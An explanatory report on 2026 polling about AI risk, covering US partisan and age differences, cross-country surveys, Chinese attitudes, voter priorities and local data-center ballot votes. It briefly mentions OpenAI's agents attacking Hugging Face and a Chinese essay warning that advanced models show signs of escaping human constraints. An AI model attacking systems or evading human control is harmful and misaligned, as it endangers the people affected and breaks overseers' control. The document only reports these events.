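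In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent said American companies should stop building powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47 percent said they should slow down. The combined 77 percent is much higher than the 55 percent who supported a slowdown in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. One reason may be that Quinnipiac asked people to choose the closest of four positions, while almost a third of the Reuters/Ipsos sample called a slowdown neither good nor bad. Both polls found far more support for slowing AI than opposition to it, but only Quinnipiac offered slowing and stopping as separate answers.

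The latest poll in Roser's comparison, published in mid-November, is from 9–13 October. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults from a randomly recruited panel. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. One third saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. More people saw a high risk of hacking (73 percent), job losses (65 percent), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62 percent) and greater inequality (54 percent).

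The drop from 73 percent to 33 percent in two weeks came from a difference in the questions, not a change in opinion. Many people who are "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival would not call the risk high. The 33 percent figure is probably the better estimate of how many Americans expect real danger, and the 73 percent figure of how many want someone to look into it.

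### Did September change people's minds?

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The best test of whether this news changed Americans' opinions is a question that one pollster asked before and after the reports came out.

Quinnipiac's question about daily life passes that test. The share expecting more harm than good was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in late September, while the share expecting more good was 34 percent both times. If the second sample was about as large as the first, chance could move the difference between the two polls by roughly five points in either direction, so a real rise of more than three points in the share expecting more harm would be surprising. That share had risen by 11 points in the 11 months before March.

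In August, 36 percent of respondents told Reuters and Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society. In September, 39 percent did, the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the margin on the difference is about four. The three-point rise may be real or due to chance.

Views about the pace of development also seem to have changed little since before the summer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 percent in February, and a YouGov poll put it at 71 percent in May. AP-NORC's figure in late September was 64 percent. The comparison is only rough, because the three polls worded the question differently and Pew let respondents say they were not sure.

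Some evidence does suggest that concern is rising. YouGov reported after its poll of 18–21 September that concerns were "rising quickly". In the Existential Risk Observatory's small surveys, Americans were more likely to name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction after the summer than in December 2025. But that question measures what comes to mind, and people can think of a danger more readily without fearing it more.

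The events of September probably moved general opinion of AI by a few points at most. They may have moved fear of extinction further, but Quinnipiac's 73 percent cannot show a change because its March release contains no figure on human survival, and the rise among liberals in YouGov's series could have happened at any time after 2023.

Opposite changes among Democrats and Republicans may also have cancelled each other out. In a poll of 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. Trump called the danger a hoax between the two polls, and some Republicans may have adopted his view. Because the pollsters used different methods, the comparison is only weak evidence of a change.

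### Age, sex and experience with AI

Young adults have the most negative view of AI's effect on society. In a survey of 1,330 people in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 53 percent of those aged 18 to 29 had a negative view and 9 percent a positive one. Among people over 65, 32 percent had a negative view and 21 percent a positive one. ABC News reported the same pattern in October, when 65 percent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over.

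Work may be part of the reason, since young people have most of their careers ahead of them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81 percent of Generation Z (born between 1997 and 2008) expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 66 percent of baby boomers. But the generations hardly differed in their general concern about AI, with 35 percent of Generation Z and 39 percent of baby boomers very concerned. And in YouGov's poll at the end of May, 28 percent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 percent of older adults. Young people are more critical of AI's effects, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are more afraid of it or want it to slow down.

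The difference between women and men is clearer. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44 percent of women and 32 percent of men were very concerned about AI, and Fox News found that women were more likely than men to support a slower pace.

People who use AI a lot tend to view it more favorably than other people do. Annenberg found that 34 percent of heavy users viewed it negatively, compared with 47 percent of light users and 46 percent of people who did not use it. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51 percent of those who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society and 27 percent expected it to be bad. Among Americans as a whole, more expected it to be bad than good.

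Yet frequent users have also been more afraid that AI will end humanity. YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about this, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Similarly, in Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything.

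These findings are compatible. Someone who uses AI every day may find it helpful and also see how capable it has become, while someone who has never tried it may think both the promises and the warnings are exaggerated. But people who never used AI were also less concerned about some of the other threats on YouGov's list, so part of the gap may reflect how much people worry about the end of the world in general.

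None of these traits predicts an individual's opinion well. Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, found that demographic traits explained only 8 percent of the variation in how concerned people were about AI. Only spirituality and being a woman had a noticeable effect, and it was small.

### Why did liberals become more worried than conservatives?

Clearer Thinking also found no significant effect of political alignment, but most national polls of 2026 show one. The current gap is recent. According to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023. The parties were level by June 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), and Democrats were ahead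 a year later. The table also includes figures from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| March 2026 | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | Quinnipiac University |
| June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | Roser |
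| 18–21 September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | ABC News |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question, and is wider when people can express strong concern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, a difference of 11 points. The shares who were very concerned differed by 21 points.

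Pew's total has stayed flat since 2023 even though the parties, like the generations, have reversed order on which is more concerned. If the parties were about equal in size, the 2023 result implies that somewhere near 60 percent of Republicans and 45 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. That share has since fallen by about ten points among Republicans and risen by about as much among Democrats. YouGov's extinction question shows a rise in concern among liberals but no matching fall among conservatives. Conservatives seem to have become more comfortable with AI in daily life but no less afraid that it might kill everyone.

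The simplest explanation is that people worry more about a powerful technology when they distrust the government that is supposed to control it. Republicans were the more concerned party under President Biden, but that was no longer true within five months of Trump's return to office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI.

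Opinions of the companies changed in the same way. The Washington Times (2026), citing the Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations, reports that Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but that by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. It links the change to the Trump administration, which has promoted AI and removed earlier federal oversight. Liberals who see AI executives beside Trump at the White House may come to distrust both the executives and their technology.

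Quinnipiac found a 21-point gap six months before Trump's "hoax" remark, so the remark cannot have started the divergence. It may have helped keep conservatives' views from changing as the warnings intensified.

How often people use AI is a weaker explanation. YouGov (2026) found in March that 18 percent of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28 percent of very conservative ones. That might help explain why liberals dislike AI, but it would wrongly suggest that they fear extinction less than conservatives do, since frequent users were more afraid of it. Age probably explains some of the change, because young adults lean liberal and their concern has risen fastest.

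No poll here tests these explanations directly, but the next Democratic presidency would provide a partial test. If distrust of the government is the main cause, liberals should become less worried and conservatives more worried, regardless of how capable the machines are by then.

Democrats are more worried about AI, but their party has no clear advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Two weeks later, when ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked a similar question, 49 percent chose neither.

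## Do people in other countries see it the same way?

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. Between January and June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries its question about AI in daily life. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16 percent of South Koreans. The median across the 25 countries was 34 percent. Israel had the largest share of adults who were more excited than concerned, at only 29 percent.

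The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG asked about trust instead and found wider differences between countries. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The share willing to trust AI ranged from 25 percent in Finland to 79 percent in Nigeria. In the same survey, 74 percent of Nigerians and 30 percent of Australians thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

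The first four columns of figures come from Poushter and colleagues and the last from Gillespie and colleagues.

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Benefits outweigh risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% | 35% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 2% | 41% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% | 30% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 44% |
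| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | 37% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 74% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 55% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 49% |
| China | not surveyed | not surveyed | not surveyed | not surveyed | 69% |

Both surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the warnings that followed, so they are a better guide to how countries differ than to how worried people are now. The polling firm Ipsos has more recent figures from 32 countries in its 2026 AI Monitor. On average, half of respondents said products and services using AI made them nervous, and about as many were excited by them, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

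### Are Asian and poorer countries more hopeful?

The Pew results only partly support the common summary of such surveys, that Asians and people in poorer countries are hopeful about AI while English speakers are anxious. In the four Asian countries east of the Middle East (India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea), an average of 24 percent were mainly concerned, compared with 46 percent in the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain. The shares who were mainly excited were much closer, at 17 and 11 percent. People in the Asian countries were less worried largely because more of them had mixed feelings or gave no answer.

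Concern doesn't closely follow national income either. In both Kenya and Sweden, 31 percent of people were mainly concerned. Brazilians were almost as concerned as Americans, and so were Greeks, at 47 percent, which suggests that anxiety about AI isn't limited to English speakers.

The Melbourne survey supports the popular summary more strongly. In the 17 countries that the International Monetary Fund classes as emerging economies, 82 percent of people felt optimistic about AI and 56 percent felt worried. In the richer countries, the figures were 61 and 64 percent. The two groups were almost equally concerned about AI's risks, at 78 and 79 percent, but people in emerging economies were more positive mainly because they expected more benefits. They were also more likely to say they had seen or experienced job losses caused by AI (46 percent, compared with 34 percent), so their optimism does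 not seem to come from ignorance of the harms.

That optimism has weakened. Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next two years, the share of Brazilians who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 71 to 44 percent, and the share of Indians from 72 to 55 percent. Across the 17 countries, the share of people who felt worried rose from 49 to 62 percent.

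### Who answers an online survey in India?

In the Melbourne sample, 87 percent of Indians, 82 percent of Egyptians and 78 percent of Nigerians had a university degree. The Egyptian and Nigerian respondents were also more urban than their countries' general populations. Gillespie and colleagues note that this is common in online surveys of emerging economies, which also tend to reach people who are younger and richer than average.

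The gap between emerging and advanced economies remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, so it doesn't come simply from comparing young Indian graduates with elderly Australians. But the survey still missed people who never go online, and adjusting the results can't supply their opinions. The survey is therefore good evidence that educated Indians are more positive about AI than educated Australians, but weaker evidence about India as a whole.

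Pew interviewed people face to face in ten countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, and their answers were very different. Nearly half of Kenyans and 35 percent of Indians had heard nothing about AI. Only 19 percent of Indians were mainly concerned about it, partly because a quarter did not say how AI made them feel. Among Indians who did answer, 26 percent were mainly concerned.

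How excited a country appears to be about AI can depend heavily on the survey's method. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covers an earlier edition of the Monitor, names Indonesia among the most excited countries. In Pew's survey, only 14 percent of Indonesians were mainly excited, slightly below the median country. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so an Indonesian who is very excited and equally nervous would count as excited in Ipsos' survey but not in Pew's.

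### Why might countries differ?

In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, Gillespie attributes much of the higher trust in emerging economies to AI's greater relative benefits there and its growing role in development. A program that gives medical advice, for example, is worth more to someone who lives far from a doctor. Consistent with this, Ipsos found that excitement about AI tended to be highest in countries where people most expected it to help their economies, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia.

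Both findings relate one opinion to another, and people who like AI for some other reason will probably also expect it to be good for the economy. A stricter test would compare opinion with actual growth, and Japan doesn't seem to fit the theory. Its economy has grown slowly for decades, but only 28 percent of Japanese people told Pew they were mainly concerned. But 70 percent told the Melbourne researchers they felt worried, so Japan's place in the ranking depends on which question is asked.

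Trust in government has been tested more. Pew asked people whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and the share who did ranged from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece. In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to have this trust than people who were mainly concerned. Countries with more trust also tend to be less concerned, but this pattern is less consistent. The correlation between a country's trust and its level of concern, calculated from Pew's published figures, is about −0.5, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Differences in trust therefore statistically account for about a quarter of the variation in concern. Australia is a clear exception, with 65 percent trusting their country to regulate AI and 49 percent mainly concerned.

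Gillespie and colleagues also tested several explanations for trust in AI together. The strongest predictor was a combination of the beliefs that current laws make AI safe and that governments, companies and other institutions will use it in the public interest. Expected benefits came second, and concern about risks had only a small effect. But part of this result is true by definition, because being confident that technology companies will use AI well is close to trusting AI. Gillespie and colleagues warn that a survey taken at a single time cannot show what causes what.

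Familiarity with AI does not seem to explain the difference between countries, though within countries it seems to make people more comfortable. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39 percent were mainly excited, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little. Between countries, the relation is weak and runs the other way. Americans had heard far more about AI than Indians or Kenyans and were more concerned. The changes since 2022 also do not suggest that using AI reduces worry. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent while worry increased.

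Finally, people in different countries may use the same answers differently. Some may tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and others may prefer the middle of any scale. If South Koreans and Japanese people tend to avoid extremes, for instance, that alone would push them towards "equally concerned and excited". Neither Pew's report nor the Melbourne study tests for this directly. A survey could test for it by describing the same imaginary person to everyone and asking how worried that person is. Differences in the ratings would then reflect how respondents use the scale.

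The Melbourne results show that habitual agreement cannot be the whole explanation. Only 48 percent of Indians agreed that AI needs regulation, the lowest share of any country, compared with 86 percent of Finns. Nigerians and Australians were furthest apart on whether benefits outweigh risks, a question that was not worded as a statement to agree or disagree with.

### Do Britons think AI could end humanity?

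Gillespie and colleagues asked about 13 risks, including hacking and the loss of human contact, but not about extinction or loss of control over AI. Pollsters have asked Britons about extinction directly.

Britons are more uneasy about AI than most, but few name it as a likely cause of human extinction. Ipsos found in 2026 that AI products made 62 percent of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50 percent across 32 countries, and that only 29 percent were excited. In the summer of 2024, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without offering any suggestions. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, estimate that 9 percent of the public would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters. Climate change came first with 58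 percent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42, pandemics with 37, and asteroids and other cosmic events with 25.

Elsey and Moss compare this with a 2023 YouGov poll that let Britons choose up to three causes from a list, in which 17 percent chose AI or robots. People chose about two causes each from YouGov's list but nearly always wrote down three of their own in the newer survey, so most causes should have scored higher there. Climate change rose from 38 to 58 percent, but AI fell by almost half. Perhaps people find the danger plausible when someone mentions it but don't think of it themselves, or perhaps they do think of it but are more embarrassed to write it down than to pick it from a list. The year between the polls might also have mattered, since warnings about extinction were in the news for much of 2023.

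Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, were the most likely to name AI. Elsey and Moss are cautious about this result because Reform voters were also much less likely to name climate change, so more of their answers could go to other issues.

The survey did not measure how likely people thought extinction was, so the 9 percent who named AI may include some who considered it a remote possibility, and the other 91 percent may include some who thought AI quite dangerous but three other things worse. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was about 15 percent, although the most common answer was about 1 percent. The British figure may also be out of date, because the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys suggest that Americans have become much more likely to name AI unprompted.

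### What do people and officials in China think?

Trump opposes a slowdown for fear of losing to China, so it matters whether anyone there shares the concern. Pew's 2025 survey did not include China, but Gillespie and colleagues surveyed people there and found some of the most positive opinions of AI in the world. Sixty-eight percent of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI, more than 80 percent felt optimistic and excited, and only 43 percent felt worried. Two thirds were still at least moderately concerned about the risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed, and job loss was at or near the top of their concerns.

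As is usual for online surveys in emerging economies, this sample had too many graduates and city dwellers and too few older people. Seventy-six percent of respondents had degrees, and 10 percent were over 65, compared with 17 percent of Chinese adults. The sample probably overrepresents people who expect to gain from AI.

A less common problem is that respondents may not feel free to answer honestly. Saying that current laws fail to make AI safe is a criticism of the government, so it is riskier than admitting to worry about losing a job to a machine. Researchers can partly avoid this problem with a list experiment. They show half the sample several harmless statements and the other half the same statements plus a sensitive one, then ask only how many each person agrees with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who hold the sensitive view, without anyone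 having to admit to it. Gillespie and colleagues asked their questions directly instead of using this method.

Fear of the authorities probably does not explain all of the enthusiasm. Nigerians were even more positive about AI, and 37 percent of them told Pew's interviewers face to face that they had little or no trust in their own country to regulate AI. The safest conclusion is that educated, urban Chinese people mostly like AI. The survey had no question about AI escaping human control, so it is unknown how many of them fear that.

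Chinese officials have become more explicit about that possibility. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, China and other countries acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities but also risks that nobody had faced before, a phrase that could cover anything from unemployment to extinction. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally. It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

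The essay is good evidence that the Party considers the argument respectable, but much weaker evidence that China's leaders would slow their own companies down. A government that believes it is behind has an obvious reason to favour global limits, and many foreigners would be suspicious if China proposed them. In Pew's survey, the median share of people who trusted China to regulate AI effectively was 27 percent, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 53 percent for the European Union. Among Americans, 13 percent trusted China, so an agreement between the two governments would be hard to defend in the United States without a way to check that China was complying.

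## Why do so few people rank AI as a top issue if so many are worried?

Most American voters who think AI will probably wipe out humanity do not treat it as one of their main political issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent of respondents thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Twenty-five percent of respondents thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

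That leaves 2 percent of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI. They are about 7 percent of the 27 percent who expected extinction, so people who expected extinction were hardly more likely to rank AI than voters in general. Because the published figures are rounded, the true overlap could be anywhere from 1 to 3 percent of voters, or 4 to 11 percent of those who expected extinction. At 11 percent, they would be more than twice as likely as other voters to rank AI, but nearly nine in ten of them would still have chosen something else.

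"Don't care" goes too far, however, because a voter with only two choices may care a great deal about the issue in third place.

### Did AI matter more to voters by October?

The Argument ran its poll before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before the warnings of September 2026. In some later polls, far more people named AI, but they could also name more issues.

In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 35 percent named AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 84 for the cost of living, 69 for health care and 64 for the war in Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Those five figures add up to 337 percent, so the average person named more than three issues. In the same survey, about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority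 for the next Congress, according to Sanders and Catalini's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026). About as many said the same of investigating the Trump administration, and about twice as many said the same of lowering the cost of living.

Far fewer people name AI when they can give only one answer. In July, the Pew Research Center asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they would most like candidates for Congress to discuss. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) lists every topic that at least 4 percent of voters mentioned, and AI is not among them. Twenty-nine percent named an economic issue. In February, Rasmussen Reports gave likely voters a list of eight issues that included education and climate change but left out AI, so nobody could choose it (*Midterm Issues*, 2026).

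The difference between 6 percent in June and 35 percent in October therefore can't show that AI became more important to voters. To find out whether it did, someone would have to ask The Argument's question again. Gallup's October poll of registered voters suggests that the top issues, at least, had not changed much. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war first. Many people seem to include AI only when their list of issues is long.

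### How much of the worry comes from the question?

Polls may also exaggerate how worried people are, which would make the gap between worry and priority look larger than it is. In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about the possibility of AI ending the human race. The same month, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Seventy-two percent said they worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10 percent said they worried a lot.

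Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who say they are "concerned about the possibility" of extinction may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that thinking about it makes them anxious. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million could honestly answer "very concerned", because the outcome is so bad.

Suggesting a cause also seems to increase concern. In a second poll that April, YouGov first asked 1,000 adult citizens about the end of the human race without giving a cause, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about nine possible causes, AI concerned 46 percent. That was fewer than nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), a pandemic (53) and climate change (52), but more than an act of God (42), an asteroid (37), a global inability to have children (31) and an alien invasion (25).

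The share of people concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity was 23 points higher than the share concerned that humanity will end, even though anyone with the first concern should also have the second. For AI the difference was only three points, which could be chance. A quarter of people were concerned about aliens, which suggests that this kind of question produces a fair amount of concern about almost anything. One in ten people were concerned about all nine causes.

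Fewer people express concern that AI will end humanity when a survey question sets a deadline or makes them choose among threats. When YouGov asked with no time limit, 44 percent said AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Rethink Priorities found that 9 percent thought this at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within 50. When it asked people to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war.

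How pollsters describe AI may matter even more. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked about "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9 percent of Americans expected more good than harm. Three months later, a Rethink Priorities poll found that 48 percent did. The two polls also offered different answer choices, which may explain part of the gap.

Agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they hear, could also inflate results such as the 70 percent of American voters who agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. Pollsters can check for it by giving half the sample the opposite statement. If 60 percent of one half agree that AI threatens humanity and 50 percent of the other half agree that it does not, at least 10 percent of people would apparently agree with both.

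Some changes in wording or question order make little difference. YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57 percent when the question included no arguments, 61 percent when it mentioned only the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60 percent when it also mentioned their critics. With about 330 people in each group, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Concern about AI ending humanity also stayed at 46 percent when YouGov stopped asking about the pause first.

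### Can you trust a poll from a campaign group?

Organisations that want stricter laws on AI commission many of the polls about it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) came out three days before the institute published its call to prohibit superintelligence. Of the 2,000 adults it surveyed, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable.

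Participants had first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. This helped ensure that they had similar machines in mind, but it also meant that they had just thought about the subject more than most voters ever do. Two thirds thought advanced AI likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards", but this result is less informative because that condition strongly suggests the answer.

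Still, the results are fairly close to those of independent pollsters. In the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), 55 percent of voters in closely fought Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, and 19 percent were more excited. Pew's national figures that year were 52 and 9 percent, though Pew also let people answer "equally both". In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

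The sponsor's choice of questions is probably a bigger problem than their wording. A group that campaigns for AI laws has little reason to pay for a question that shows voters care more about the price of food. Someone who read only such polls would learn that most people want regulation, but not how few of them are likely to vote based on it.

### Why might worried voters choose other issues?

Some people who call extinction likely may have no settled opinion and just be giving the pollster an answer. Rethink Priorities warned that polls on an unfamiliar subject can collect such "pseudo-opinions". But the answers in its survey were not random, since people who thought extinction more likely also worried more about AI and were more likely to support a pause.

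Polls might miss some of the fear. Rethink Priorities asked people to guess how many Americans considered extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18 percent, twice the 9 percent who said so themselves. Some people may have kept quiet about a belief that sounds irrational, or respondents may have guessed badly. A pollster could learn more by asking the same people about extinction twice, a few months apart. If many switched between "likely" and "unlikely" for no apparent reason, their answers would be weak evidence of what they believe.

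People may rank AI low partly because the danger seems far off, since fewer expect extinction within ten years than within 50. A voter choosing a member of Congress for the next two years could reasonably leave a problem of the 2070s for later. But 49 percent of the Future of Life Institute's sample expected superhuman AI within five years. Distance in time could explain a low ranking from these people only if they expect the disaster to come long after superhuman AI arrives.

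Voters may also feel that they can't do anything about the risks from AI, though the evidence for this is indirect. Rethink Priorities found that expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted worry better than expecting extinction did. It suggested that people feel they have more control over ordinary harms, such as losing a job, and so spend more time thinking about how to adapt to them. It also suggested that a question about harm in general may predict worry better because it covers every kind of harm. Asking people whether they think their vote could reduce the risk would be more informative.

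There is better evidence that more immediate worries reduce concern about extinction. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27 percent. Many people also see AI as more of a problem for society than for themselves, and hardly anyone sees it as more of a problem for themselves. In a Clearer Thinking study of 403 Americans, described by Travis M. in *What’s scaring people about AI?*, 55 percent were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35 percent about its effects on their own lives. They worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

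Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Voters in the magazine's poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls showed that ending the national right to it was unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that AI will become a leading issue only through a crisis.

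Voters who fear losing their jobs to AI may name the economy as their top issue, so the 6 percent may understate how much AI matters to them.

More immediate worries explain why few voters rank AI as a top issue, but not why expecting extinction seems to make so little difference. A voter who believes AI will kill everyone should be more likely to put AI in the top two than one who is equally worried about rent but doesn't believe this. Since the two groups choose AI at such similar rates, many of the 27 percent probably hold the belief weakly, expect the disaster much later or doubt that voting can prevent it.

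### Is there a party to vote for?

A voter who does rank AI first has no obvious way to act on it. In Pew's July survey, 23 percent of adults agreed with the Republicans on AI, 22 percent with the Democrats, and 51 percent with neither. The share agreeing with neither was higher for AI than for any of the other 11 policy areas Daniller and colleagues report, and the budget deficit came next at 33 percent. In an NBC News poll that The Greek Courier (2026) reported in March, 20 percent of voters thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19 percent thought Democrats were. Neither party scored as low on any other issue in the poll.

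This is a plausible reason not to name AI as a voting issue, but the influence could also run the other way, with politicians neglecting AI because they think it isn't a priority for voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 6 percent thought AI and data centers would be among voters' three most important issues, while 93 percent said inflation and the cost of living. People can also care about an issue even if they agree with neither party on it. A third of adults agreed with neither party on the deficit, but about half of registered voters in the October AP-NORC survey wanted Congress to make it a high priority.

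### What do the votes on data centers show?

On 3 November 2026, some Americans could vote on data centers as well as answer polls about AI. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states, and voters sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B, a news site.

These votes are strong evidence that people will act against the AI industry, but weak evidence that they fear extinction. Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which would be equally good reasons to reject a data center that wasn't used for AI. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had grown more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the previous year.

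The timing also suggests that fear of extinction is not an important cause of opposition to data centers. In May, seven in ten Americans already opposed an AI data center in their area, and 48 percent were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones 2026). In late September, after weeks of warnings about human survival, Quinnipiac found that 72 percent opposed one. If fear of extinction were an important cause, we would expect a clearer rise, although the two pollsters may have worded the question differently.

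Someone who does fear superintelligence also gains little by keeping a data center out of one town, because the company can build it in the next county and train an equally dangerous model there. Some voters may have hoped to slow the whole industry, but a national law would do that better. The places that held votes were also not a random sample of the country, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where residents already object.

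The votes fit the explanations that people put nearer worries first and that they feel helpless about AI. A data center affects people's bills and the view from their homes, and a few thousand votes can stop it. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University told EconoTimes that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". In Gallup's October poll, 30 percent of registered voters called data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. To find out whether fear of extinction influenced the votes, researchers could ask voters for their reasons in exit polls, or compare these results with votes on factories that use as much water and power but are unrelated to AI.

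## How likely do AI researchers think a catastrophe is?

AI researchers' most quoted estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent. It comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The newest published answers date from October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and were more than three years old by December 2026.

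The 2024 results should have replaced them, but AI Impacts does not seem to have published the new results by December 2026. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) asked other forum users for something more recent, and Grace replied on 30 July that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace later answered the survey's critics, still listed them as "coming soon".

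### How the 2023 survey worked

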